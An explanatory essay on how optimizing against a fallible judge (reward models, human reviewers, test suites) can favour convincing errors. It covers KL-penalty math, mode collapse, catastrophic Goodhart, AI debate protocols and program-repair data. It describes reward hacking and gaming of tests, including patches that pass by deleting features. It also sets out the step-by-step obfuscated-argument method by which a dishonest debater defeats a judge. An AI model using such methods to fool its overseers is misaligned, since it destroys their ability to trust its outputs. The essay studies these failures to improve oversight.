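| 0.02 | 57% | about 0% | 43% | 0.94 |
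| 0.01 | 1% | about 0% | 99% | 1.00 |

Moderate pressure greatly improves the outputs in this model, because it mainly removes plain errors. But a convincing error scores 0.1 more than a correct output, which multiplies its relative probability by exp(0.1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. Correct outputs start out 200 times as likely as convincing errors, but become less likely than them once β falls below 0.019. The average score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

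This can happen without training the model. If a developer draws 25 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it is correct about 97 per cent of the time. The best of 100 is correct 90 per cent of the time, and the best of 5,000 less than 1 per cent. Leike's plan allowed for a hundred ideas or a million. With this judge, the top-scoring idea would usually be correct out of a hundred but almost never out of a million. As with Armstrong's siren worlds, the rare bad outputs are selected because they score highest.

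The numbers are invented, and the reversal happens only if convincing errors score higher than correct outputs. If both scored 0.9, correct outputs would keep their 200-fold lead at any β.

The reversal can also happen with an accept-or-reject judge whose verdicts vary from one reading to the next, because training then responds to each output's chance of acceptance. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with a noisy judge. In their model, the outcome depends on J, the rate at which the judge accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. Training eliminates errors if J is above zero and makes them dominant if J is below zero. Noise that leaves J positive only slows learning, so training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to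 write Python code and added artificial noise to the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The model gives every incorrect output the same chance of acceptance. If some errors are more convincing than others, a judge that starts out better than chance, as most do, can lose that advantage during training. Suppose the scores in the table are chances of acceptance. Before training, the judge accepts 90 per cent of correct outputs and 30 per cent of incorrect ones, so J is 0.6. Training removes plain errors fastest, so convincing ones make up a growing share of the errors that remain, and the false acceptance rate rises. At β = 0.083 it reaches 90 per cent and J is zero. The share of correct outputs peaks there, at 98.1 per cent, and any further pressure lowers it. Rad and colleagues note that both rates can drift during training and that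 J gives only the current direction of learning, so a developer who measured J once, at the start, would not be able to predict the change.

### How real training departs from the optimum

Without the penalty, as Dymetman points out, every distribution over accepted outputs gets the same perfect score, including one that gives a single accepted answer every time. The filtered model therefore scores no better than the others, and which distribution a model ends up with depends on how it learns.

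Rad and colleagues analyzed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above average. They group answers into "modes", or ways of solving a problem. Among modes that score equally well, the one that was most likely at the start eventually dominates. A mistaken method that always passes earns the same reward as a correct one.

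Suppose a model has ten correct methods, each with 5 per cent of its probability, and one mistaken method with 10 per cent that the judge always accepts. Correct answers start out five times as common as mistaken ones among those accepted. By Rad and colleagues' dynamics, the model still ends up using only the mistaken method, because it is more common than any single correct one. If all the correct answers had used one method, the model would have ended up using that method instead. A base distribution whose accepted answers are mostly correct can therefore lead to a model that is always wrong, depending on how the correct answers are divided among methods.

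A weak penalty does not reliably prevent this collapse. A real network usually can't represent p* exactly, and Dymetman shows what may happen then, using a toy problem with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model stays close to the filtered model and gives valid outputs 93 per cent of the time. Another puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output and gives valid outputs 98 per cent of the time. When β is small enough, the second candidate scores better on the objective, even though it is much further from the filtered model.

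*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the aim of maximizing average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that the optimum itself can also be narrow, either when the penalty is weak or when all the accepted answers earn the same reward. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's relative probabilities for those answers, so a model that strongly favours one of them before training will still favour it afterwards.

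A strong penalty can make a model much worse at some tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares penalties of different strengths on a small Qwen model with a method that keeps rehearsing verified solutions found during training. With the strongest penalty, β = 0.3, the model kept its solutions more varied on one task, PantryPlan, and succeeded within eight attempts 83 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for rehearsal. On another task, MathIR, it succeeded only 21 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for rehearsal. Developers therefore have a reason to weaken the penalty even where a fallible judge makes this risky.

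Some methods weaken the penalty indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called ProRL that periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference eventually stalls progress. But after each replacement, the penalty no longer counts how far the model has already moved. If a model reached the optimum for β = 0.1, took the result as its new reference, and continued this way for ten rounds in total, the exponents would add up and it would finish at the optimum for a single round with β = 0.01. In the worked example, this takes the model from 98 per cent correct to 99 per cent convincing errors, although no round applies more pressure than the first.

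### Scores with no upper limit

Every score so far has been between 0 and 1. The reward models in RLHF often give scores with no fixed maximum, so it matters how often extreme scores occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the judge's score as the true value of an output plus an error, and distinguishes heavy-tailed from light-tailed distributions. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of exceeding some level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. In a light-tailed one, such as the bell curve, extreme values are far rarer.

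If the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, there is always another model with as high an average score as you like and as small a KL divergence from the base model as you like. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A new model could copy the base model except that, one time in 10,000, it gives an output that scores above a million. Its average score rises by about 100 or more, and its KL divergence is only about 0.003. If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t) instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 100, some 30,000 times as large.

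When the judge's errors produce the extreme scores, the new model is hardly any better than the base model, because nearly all of its outputs are the same as the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for p* also fails for heavy-tailed scores, because exp(r/β) grows faster than the probabilities shrink. Z is then infinite, and no distribution is best.

With light tails the result can be the opposite. If the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value under p* grows without limit as β falls. Kwa and colleagues proved similar results, under slightly stronger conditions, for a judge who keeps every output above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept outputs falls back to the base model's average if errors are heavy-tailed, but keeps growing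 if they are light-tailed. This is because an enormous total most likely comes from one enormous error when errors are heavy-tailed, while with light-tailed errors a high true value has to contribute.

Kwa and colleagues then collected scores from two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, for 30,000 random strings of tokens (the units of text that models process) and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though the medium-sized model's scores on random strings were harder to classify. This is mild evidence against the catastrophic case for these reward models, and they did not claim that the result would hold for future ones.

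Light tails are not enough for safety, because the good result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models don't meet this condition. In their example, a judge's errors average zero at every level of true value and are never heavy-tailed. The true values follow a standard bell curve centered on zero. The judge scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right, but his scores for middling ones vary widely. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs that he overrated, so as the threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs that pass goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues also use this kind of dependence to explain why other researchers have measured quality falling as optimization against reward models continues.

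They also acknowledge that a catastrophic model may exist without training ever finding it. A bounded score would rule out such a model. But in the worked example, convincing errors still take over once β is small enough, even though no score exceeds 1. A bound limits the size of the judge's errors but does not correct his ranking.

Later work changed the assumptions. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes making rare outputs common much more heavily. For a wide class of tails, a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the average score bounded. This bound on the score doesn't guarantee that high-scoring outputs are correct. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and distinguishes degrees of harm by how heavy the error's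 tail is relative to the true goal's.

### Errors that exist but are hard to find

A convincing falsehood does harm only if the search finds it. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counts of possible AI systems with the creationist argument that evolution could not have produced some biological structure because the odds were one in 10^77. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than drawing new ones at random. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so changing one into the other is fairly easy. Gyges argues that the size of a space doesn't matter as long as it is smooth enough for a search to improve step by step.

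This is a good objection to the count, but it does not always favour the judge. If a series of small changes can each make a mistaken proposal slightly more persuasive, a search can reach a convincing falsehood that random sampling would never have produced.

Cryptographers design hash functions so that a search can't approach a match step by step. One such function, SHA-256, turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint. Someone who downloads a file can compare its fingerprint with the published one and accept the file if they match, so the comparison acts as the judge. About 2^744 of the possible 1,000-bit files share any given fingerprint, and only one of them is the right file. This ratio is far worse than the one in 2^100 given for alignment proposals, yet a match is excellent evidence that the file is the right one. Changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its fingerprint,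 so a near miss gives no hint about what to try next, and an attacker would need around 2^256 attempts to find a different file that matches by brute force. The counting argument's conclusion is therefore false here, even though its step 4 is true.

Finding a *collision*, which is any pair of files with the same fingerprint, is easier, but for SHA-256 it still takes about 2^128 attempts by brute force. Cryptographers believe this is out of reach, but they cannot prove it, and similar beliefs have been wrong before. Researchers found collisions for the hash function MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, after people had relied on both for years.

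Computationally sound proof systems depend on the same kind of belief. They give up an ordinary proof checker's guarantee that no false proof will pass, so that a short, quickly checked proof can confirm the result of a very long computation. Many false proofs would pass, but cryptographers believe nobody with realistic computing power can find one.

Many of these systems began as conversations in which a verifier asks the prover random questions. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the verifier. The prover generates the questions by hashing the proof so far, and security depends on the assumption that he can't steer the hash towards easy questions. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this can fail for a widely studied proof system. Someone who can choose the program that a proof is about can design it to predict the questions, and can then prove a false statement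 about its output. The attack applies to particular programs, not to every use of the method. But it shows that convincing falsehoods can go unfound for years until someone thinks of a new way to construct them.

Nobody has a comparable reason to think that convincing falsehoods are hard to find when the judge is a human reader or a reward model. Unlike a hash function, both give partial credit, which a search can use. Kwa and colleagues ran a thousand steps of an optimizer that uses a reward model's gradients to look for changes that would raise a text's score. It found a string of tokens that scored 2.2, compared with 0.3 for the average response. The Llama chat model would write that string about once in 10^582 attempts, so nobody would have found it by sampling.

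Reinforcement learning works from samples, and Rad and colleagues show that in their model it can never create a mode to which the base model gives zero probability. But each round of training shifts the distribution that the next round samples from. An error far too rare to appear at the start can therefore become likely enough to be sampled later, if the steps towards it also raise the score.

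## How fast scrutiny removes convincing errors in theory

A judge with more time or better help rejects errors that fooled him before. Christiano relied on this when he said that long evaluations with informed critics make it easier to do good work than to trick the judge. If Christiano is right, the set of outputs the judge accepts shrinks towards the correct ones as scrutiny increases, and the counting argument's conclusion depends on how fast it shrinks.

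### A guess about the persuasive set

In the 2022 thread, someone asked whether the 2^200 promising proposals would still look promising after a top researcher, such as Christiano, had studied one for a week. The commenter who had suggested the number guessed how the set would shrink, assuming that people can always find the truth eventually. The last column below adds the chance that a random member of the set is correct, if 2^100 proposals are correct and the judge accepts them all.

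| Scrutiny | Persuasive proposals | Chance that a random one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation in a training loop | 2^300 | 1 in 2^200 |
| Christiano thinks for a day | 2^250 | 1 in 2^150 |
| Christiano thinks for a month | 2^200 | 1 in 2^100 |
| Christiano thinks for five years | 2^150 | 1 in 2^50 |

Five years of thought reduces the number of convincing falsehoods by a factor of about 10^45, but even then only one persuasive proposal in 10^15 is correct. Increasing the time from a month to five years, a factor of sixty, reduces the number of convincing falsehoods by 50 bits, or a factor of about 10^15. If another sixtyfold increase removed another 50 bits, removing the last 50 would take 300 years of thought.

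These odds apply only if the source picks uniformly among proposals. Suppose instead that a model writes about 1,000 incorrect proposals for each correct one, which puts its base distribution ten bits short of even odds. A judge with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 then brings the odds to about even, and a ratio of 100,000 makes 99 per cent of accepted proposals correct. A ratio of 1,000 would leave a source that starts 200 bits short still 190 bits short.

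The two main replies to the counting argument therefore depend on each other. Better scrutiny isn't enough if the source samples outputs uniformly, and a source that favours correct outputs may still need a good judge to remove its errors.

### Checking the same output again

A judge can raise the likelihood ratio by checking more than once. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 5 per cent of the errors, which gave a ratio of 20. If the judge accepts 5 per cent of the remaining errors in an independent second check, the ratio rises to 400, and a third such check raises it to 8,000. Repeated checks don't raise the ratio if the judge misses the same errors each time.

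Most real checks probably lie between these extremes. In the middle columns of this table, a small share of the errors passes every check, and each check has an independent chance of catching the rest. A single check still accepts 5 per cent of all errors.

| Checks | All misses independent | 1 error in 1,000 fools every check | 1 error in 100 fools every check | Every check misses the same errors |
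|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% correct | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 23% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 89% | 47% | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 9% | 2% |

If a share h of the errors passes every check, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/h. When one error in 100 passes every check, at most about 9 per cent of the accepted outputs are correct, however many checks are run. Copies of the same model, or readers with the same training, are likely to miss the same errors. Training on the judge's approval can also raise h, because it favours errors that pass.

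In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove a limit on how often a person who questions a model will accept a false claim. The proof needs a bound on how often each check passes a false claim, whatever has happened in the conversation so far, but it doesn't require the checks to be independent. A second check that misses everything the first one missed has a bound of 100 per cent, so passing it adds no evidence. The theory assumes these bounds, and whoever uses it must justify them.

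Random selection can provide such a bound. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements about speakers and rooms. An organizer who checks one at random has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing a faulty schedule, however convincing the model's defense of it is. If the schedule breaks 20 requirements, checking 27 different ones at random has a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If it breaks only one, the organizer has to check 190 of the 200 for the same chance.

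Each extra check also gives a correct output another chance to fail. A person who wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct outputs at each of three independent checks rejects 27 per cent overall. As Leike noted, a model can make up for lost proposals by writing more, but people then have more to check. If the total effort is fixed, adding checks leaves less attention for each.

Splitting the work can still help. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person has to verify the product of two matrices. Five small randomized checks keep both kinds of error within the chosen limits, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort does not. The example assumes how difficult each task is, so it shows what is possible but not how people would perform.

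### Letting an opponent choose what to check

Most random checks land on sound steps. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a second AI system to point a human judge to the weak ones. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge then picks the winner. Each system can win only if the other loses, so exposing the other's errors helps it win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

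Counting primes shows how this could work. Suppose a system claims that there are 37,607,912,019 primes below a trillion, one more than the true number. The judge can't count them, but the system must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to its total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the figures must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The system then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. After 40 rounds the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If the opponent always picks a wrong half, the judge never accepts a false total.

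Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial-time computations (those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size) can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any two-player game of moderate length. A judge who only checks a submitted solution is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be verified quickly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little of such a debate, because the number of bits read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

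Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the opponent must know how many primes lie in each half. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. It argues that research on supervising such systems should focus on what they can learn.

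Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies and worried about several problems with debate in practice. A much stronger system might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. A judge might also hold a false belief too firmly for any argument to change it, even when both systems can identify it as false.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose when people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the error.

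1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like one an honest debater would make, and be strong enough to support the answer if the judge grants it.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
4. Support the claim in the same way, and keep going.

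After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated many false claims that help support the answer. Each claim was plausible when introduced, so nothing distinguishes the false ones from the true ones.

A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater says it has no prime factors (other than itself). He picks some number X and claims that no factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without information about the factors. If the opponent picks one to challenge, the dishonest debater splits that range in two, and the opponent faces the same problem again.

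The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument and insist that the proof behind the primality test must contain an error somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other rejects without naming a faulty step. Suppose the judge checks one random step of a million-step argument. A correct argument always passes, and an argument with one flaw passes 999,999 times in a million. The likelihood ratio for a pass is about 1.000001, so passing hardly changes the odds that the argument is correct.

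Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example itself to defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof of the test. They found no comparable way to expose the physics arguments. A judge cannot identify these by their length, because honest arguments can be just as long. The two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out each had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written down. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

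They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if checking random parts would reveal a problem if there were one. The argument must be either short enough for these checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. They also believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments. Their evidence for how often obfuscation succeeds is informal, consisting of examples rather than a success rate. But it weakens Christiano's later remark about critics who point out holes, because a critic may know that an argument has a hole and still be unable to point to it.

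### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. One system, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last claim directly.

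The prover earns points at the start if the estimator agrees with the prover's answer. In later rounds, the prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors and loses points for getting it wrong. If neither system can find a flaw in the estimates, the estimator wins.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, but gives the main claim almost no chance because it can tell that one subclaim must be false. The prover therefore gains almost no points at the start. If it picks a subclaim at random for a human to judge and bets that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points once in ten, so on average it gains nothing, even though the estimator can't locate the flaw.

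The theorem gives two bounds. Write d for the number of rounds and ρ for a measure of how fragile the argument is. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim can make sure, on nearly all questions, that

> its average payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

Against any prover, some estimator can ensure that

> average payoff ≤ share of questions answered correctly ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error term that shrinks as the estimator does more computation. If η is small enough, a prover whose payoff is close to 1/ρ^(d+1) must be answering nearly all questions correctly.

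The first bound requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim holds if most studies support it, and two thirds do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong before the majority changes, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of its q subclaims to be true, as most long proofs do, ρ is q.

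The protocol stops a dishonest prover whether or not the arguments are stable. But if the only arguments for a correct answer are unstable, an honest prover loses too, because the protocol can't distinguish its argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that systems might prove mathematical claims in a form that software can check, and use the new protocol for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

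The guarantee also applies only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing one by the proof's method requires the correct answers at every step, so developers could not use that method for training. The computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three and about a billion for ten. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

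### How the structure of an argument sets the speed

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol that works on each question individually and covers the same class of problems. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent, who doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, picks one at random with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. The prover must defend that subclaim in the same way, and a human judges the claim that remains after d rounds.

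If the prover's original answer is wrong, the prover loses each run with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Suppose every claim depends on a majority of 99 papers, two thirds of which are supposed to support it, and the debate goes five levels deep. With ρ at 4, each run has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, so about 3,000 runs catch it with 95 per cent probability. Checking everything would take 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, judgments. If only 50 of the 99 papers are supposed to support a claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn it. The opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Rather than require that, the rules make the prover lose.

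Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. The judge and an honest opponent together need on the order of ρ^d verdicts to find the flaw. For a proof of about a million steps, split in half twenty times, ρ is 2 and d is 20, so they need about a million verdicts, and debate offers no real advantage over checking steps at random.

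Christiano expected the effect of scrutiny to depend on the kind of work. In this theory, the effect depends on how many parts of an argument must be wrong at the same time before its conclusion fails.

However, the theory defines the human's verdict on the last claim as correct. Suppose the human gets 1 per cent of these verdicts wrong at random. In the example with 3,000 runs, an honest prover would lose about 30 of them and a dishonest one about 33. A rule that rejects any answer after one loss would reject nearly every correct answer, and telling the two provers apart would take many more runs. If the human consistently misjudges a certain kind of claim, more runs do not help.

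### Whether checking is easier than producing

These protocols are based on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Wentworth has argued that this is not true in general. He wrote that people often take the idea from problems in NP, but these examples are biased because NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, he pointed out that writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

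A critic replied that people's confidence comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The critic also thought that Wentworth's example depends on borderline cases. Making a pile of sand more than six inches tall is easy, while checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments. But the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program that does not obviously do so.

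Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't. He thought reviewing seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing a problem were punishable by death. The critic replied that nobody would be competent to write papers then either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to delegate work to AI.

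The critic granted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere, but argued that flaws are usually easy to confirm once pointed out, and that AI systems can do the searching. As evidence, the critic cited entries in a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, finding that laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks once someone pointed them out. Wentworth did not find the lack of harder examples reassuring, since people would mostly fail to notice them. The critic suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputes about software by attacking it.

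Another commenter gave a formal argument in reply that, for any fixed yes-or-no problem, checking a proof need not be harder than finding one, because the checker can ignore the submitted proof and use the finder's method instead. This is correct, but it doesn't help a judge who is weaker than the system he is checking.

Wentworth is right that checking isn't always easier, but his counterexample has little bearing on a judge who may refuse unclear work. Obfuscated arguments are a more serious problem for the critic. Confirming the flaw is as easy as the critic expects, since anyone given a factor of RSA-2048 can confirm it by division, but no critic can find the flaw. A commenter raised the related difficulty that fixing each problem an AI system reports doesn't establish that none remain.

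The critic's advice to send unclear work back still has some merit, because Li and colleagues' protocol does this when it rejects arguments that are too sensitive to single errors. Sending work back helps only if the author can replace the fragile argument with a robust one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open which real problems allow this. An alignment proposal that fails if any one of a hundred points is wrong would not be robust enough as written.

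## Direct counts in program repair

Nobody can list every alignment proposal that would convince a reader, so the ratio in Wentworth's argument remains a guess. But in automatic program repair, researchers have counted both the outputs that pass and the outputs that are correct. A repair system starts with a program with a known bug and a test suite, which is a set of inputs with the right output for each. At least one test fails because of the bug. The system generates many patches, or small changes to the code, and keeps those that make the program pass every test. The test suite takes the place of the reader, so a patch that passes without fixing the bug is a convincing falsehood.

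### Counting the patches that pass

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied their repair systems SPR and Prophet on 69 bugs in eight large open-source applications, including the image library libtiff and the PHP interpreter. Both systems look for statements that run mostly when tests fail, then try a fixed set of edits on each. An edit might add a condition to an "if" statement or swap one variable for another.

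To test the effect of search size, Long and Rinard let the systems edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without each of two extensions to the menu. This gave 16 search spaces for each bug and 1,104 in total. For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one. The largest number of correct patches in any space was four.

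They then ran both systems on those 24 bugs for up to 12 hours per space and recorded every patch that passed the tests. Outside php, there were typically hundreds to a thousand times as many passing patches as correct ones. So step 4 of the counting argument, that convincing falsehoods vastly outnumber correct outputs in the accepted set, is true for most of these test suites.

The php interpreter was the exception. Its test suite has 8,471 cases, while the other applications' suites have between 12 and 773. The table gives Prophet's results in the baseline space, which covers 200 statements and uses neither extension.

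| | Seven other applications | php |
|---|---|---|
| Passing patches found in 12 hours | 2,564 | 285 |
| Correct patches among them | 7 | 18 |
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 6 | 13 |
| Bugs where the first passing patch was correct | 5 | 10 |

About one in 366 passing patches was correct outside php, compared with about one in 16 in php. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's stronger tests. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the php bugs with a weaker test suite, and the applications differ in other ways too. For three of the php bugs, every passing patch was correct, but for several others, passing patches outnumbered correct ones by a factor of ten to a hundred.

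### The first patch that passes

If a repair system offers the first passing patch it finds, the order in which it tries patches has the same role as a language model's base distribution. SPR orders patches by hand-written rules, such as trying changes to existing conditions before most other edits. Prophet learned its order from human developers' patches, using features of each patch and the surrounding code. Both systems search the same candidate patches and use the same tests.

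The baseline space contained a correct patch for 19 bugs. SPR's first passing patch was correct for 11 of them and Prophet's for 15. Outside php, Prophet succeeded on five of six bugs, even though only one passing patch in 366 was correct. This is direct evidence against step 5 of the argument, because the search did not return each kind of output in proportion to how many there were.

Long and Rinard also calculated how many bugs a developer would fix by reviewing up to ten passing patches for each. Outside php, the developer would find a correct patch for five bugs using Prophet's order and for 2.1 on average using a random order. The order made little difference in php, where the tests had already removed most of the errors. The figures there are 11 and 10.4.

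The random result outside php also shows that the pooled ratio is a little misleading. If every bug had one correct patch in 366, ten random picks would succeed less than 3 per cent of the time, but they would succeed for about a third of the six bugs. Most of the wrong patches must therefore belong to a few bugs with very long lists, and the odds for the other bugs were better than one in 366.

The success rates, however, leave out bugs with no correct patch to find. Among the 24 bugs in the timed runs, Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 and wrong for seven, and it found no passing patch for the other two within 12 hours. For the 45 bugs that Long and Rinard left out of these runs, any passing patch would have been wrong. A developer with a new bug doesn't know which group it belongs to, so they should trust a passing patch less than 15 out of 19 would suggest.

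### Why larger spaces gave fewer repairs

Allowing more statements and more kinds of edit raised the number of bugs with a correct patch in the space from 19 to 24. Both systems nevertheless repaired fewer bugs:

| | SPR, baseline | SPR, largest space | Prophet, baseline | Prophet, largest space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| First passing patch correct | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
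| Wrong patch passed first | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing passed within 12 hours | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The largest space has more than ten times as many candidates as the baseline, so the systems often ran out of time. It also has more wrong patches that pass the tests, and the systems often found one of these before the correct patch.

One comparison in Long and Rinard's data separates the two effects. When they allowed Prophet to write more complicated conditions for the php bugs, still with 200 statements, it never ran out of time, and the space still held a correct patch for 13 bugs. But the number of passing patches rose from 285 to 447, and the first passing patch was correct for seven bugs instead of ten. So the number of convincing falsehoods matters when the ranking doesn't put the new ones behind the correct patch.

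These counts cover only small edits from a fixed set, and only the patches that the systems managed to test in 12 hours, which is a small part of the largest spaces. All the correct patches in the spaces matched the developer's fix, which made them easy to identify, but a harder bug may have many correct fixes that look nothing like the developer's. Long and Rinard also counted patches rather than behaviours. Two conditions can be written differently and always give the same result, so some of the wrong patches may be duplicates, as padded programs are.

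### Repairs that deleted the feature

Earlier repair systems had no comparable ranking, and their record is much worse. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of three of them. The developers of GenProg had reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs, those of AE 54 of the same 105, and those of RSRepair all 24 that they tried. (Long and Rinard's 69 bugs come from the same set, without 36 entries that turned out to be deliberate changes.)

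| System | Patches examined | Pass the tests | Correct | Passing patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of these patches failed the tests they were supposed to have passed, because the system's checks were much weaker than its designers thought. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a patch could produce the wrong image and still pass. For php, the script that ran the tests was written in php and ran on the patched interpreter. If a patch crashed the interpreter, the system could record the crash as a pass.

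Few of the patches that actually passed were correct. Nobody had designed the incorrect ones to fool anyone. Typically, only the test that exposed the bug used the affected feature, so deleting the relevant code was enough to pass. A libtiff patch removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code. A gzip patch left the program unable to decompress ordinary files.

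Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see how much the elaborate search methods contributed. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, at least as many as any of the other systems.

They also repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each of GenProg's wrong patches, and ran it again. It found 13 new passing patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found no passing patches. The stricter tests had eliminated the convincing falsehoods, but GenProg still hadn't found correct patches to replace them.

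One likely reason is that GenProg had hardly any correct patches to find. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those patches were in GenProg's space. GenProg's search also had little to guide it. It favoured patches that passed more tests, but the unpatched program usually failed only one test, so there was no partial progress to reward.

Human developers work with the same test suites, and their patches are usually correct. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the developers' broader understanding of the program and their wish to fix it properly. Their comparison supports Christiano's first objection to the counting argument, that it should apply equally to human authors. The tests would accept the same wrong patches from a person as from GenProg, but people seldom write them.

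### Ten million programs for one example

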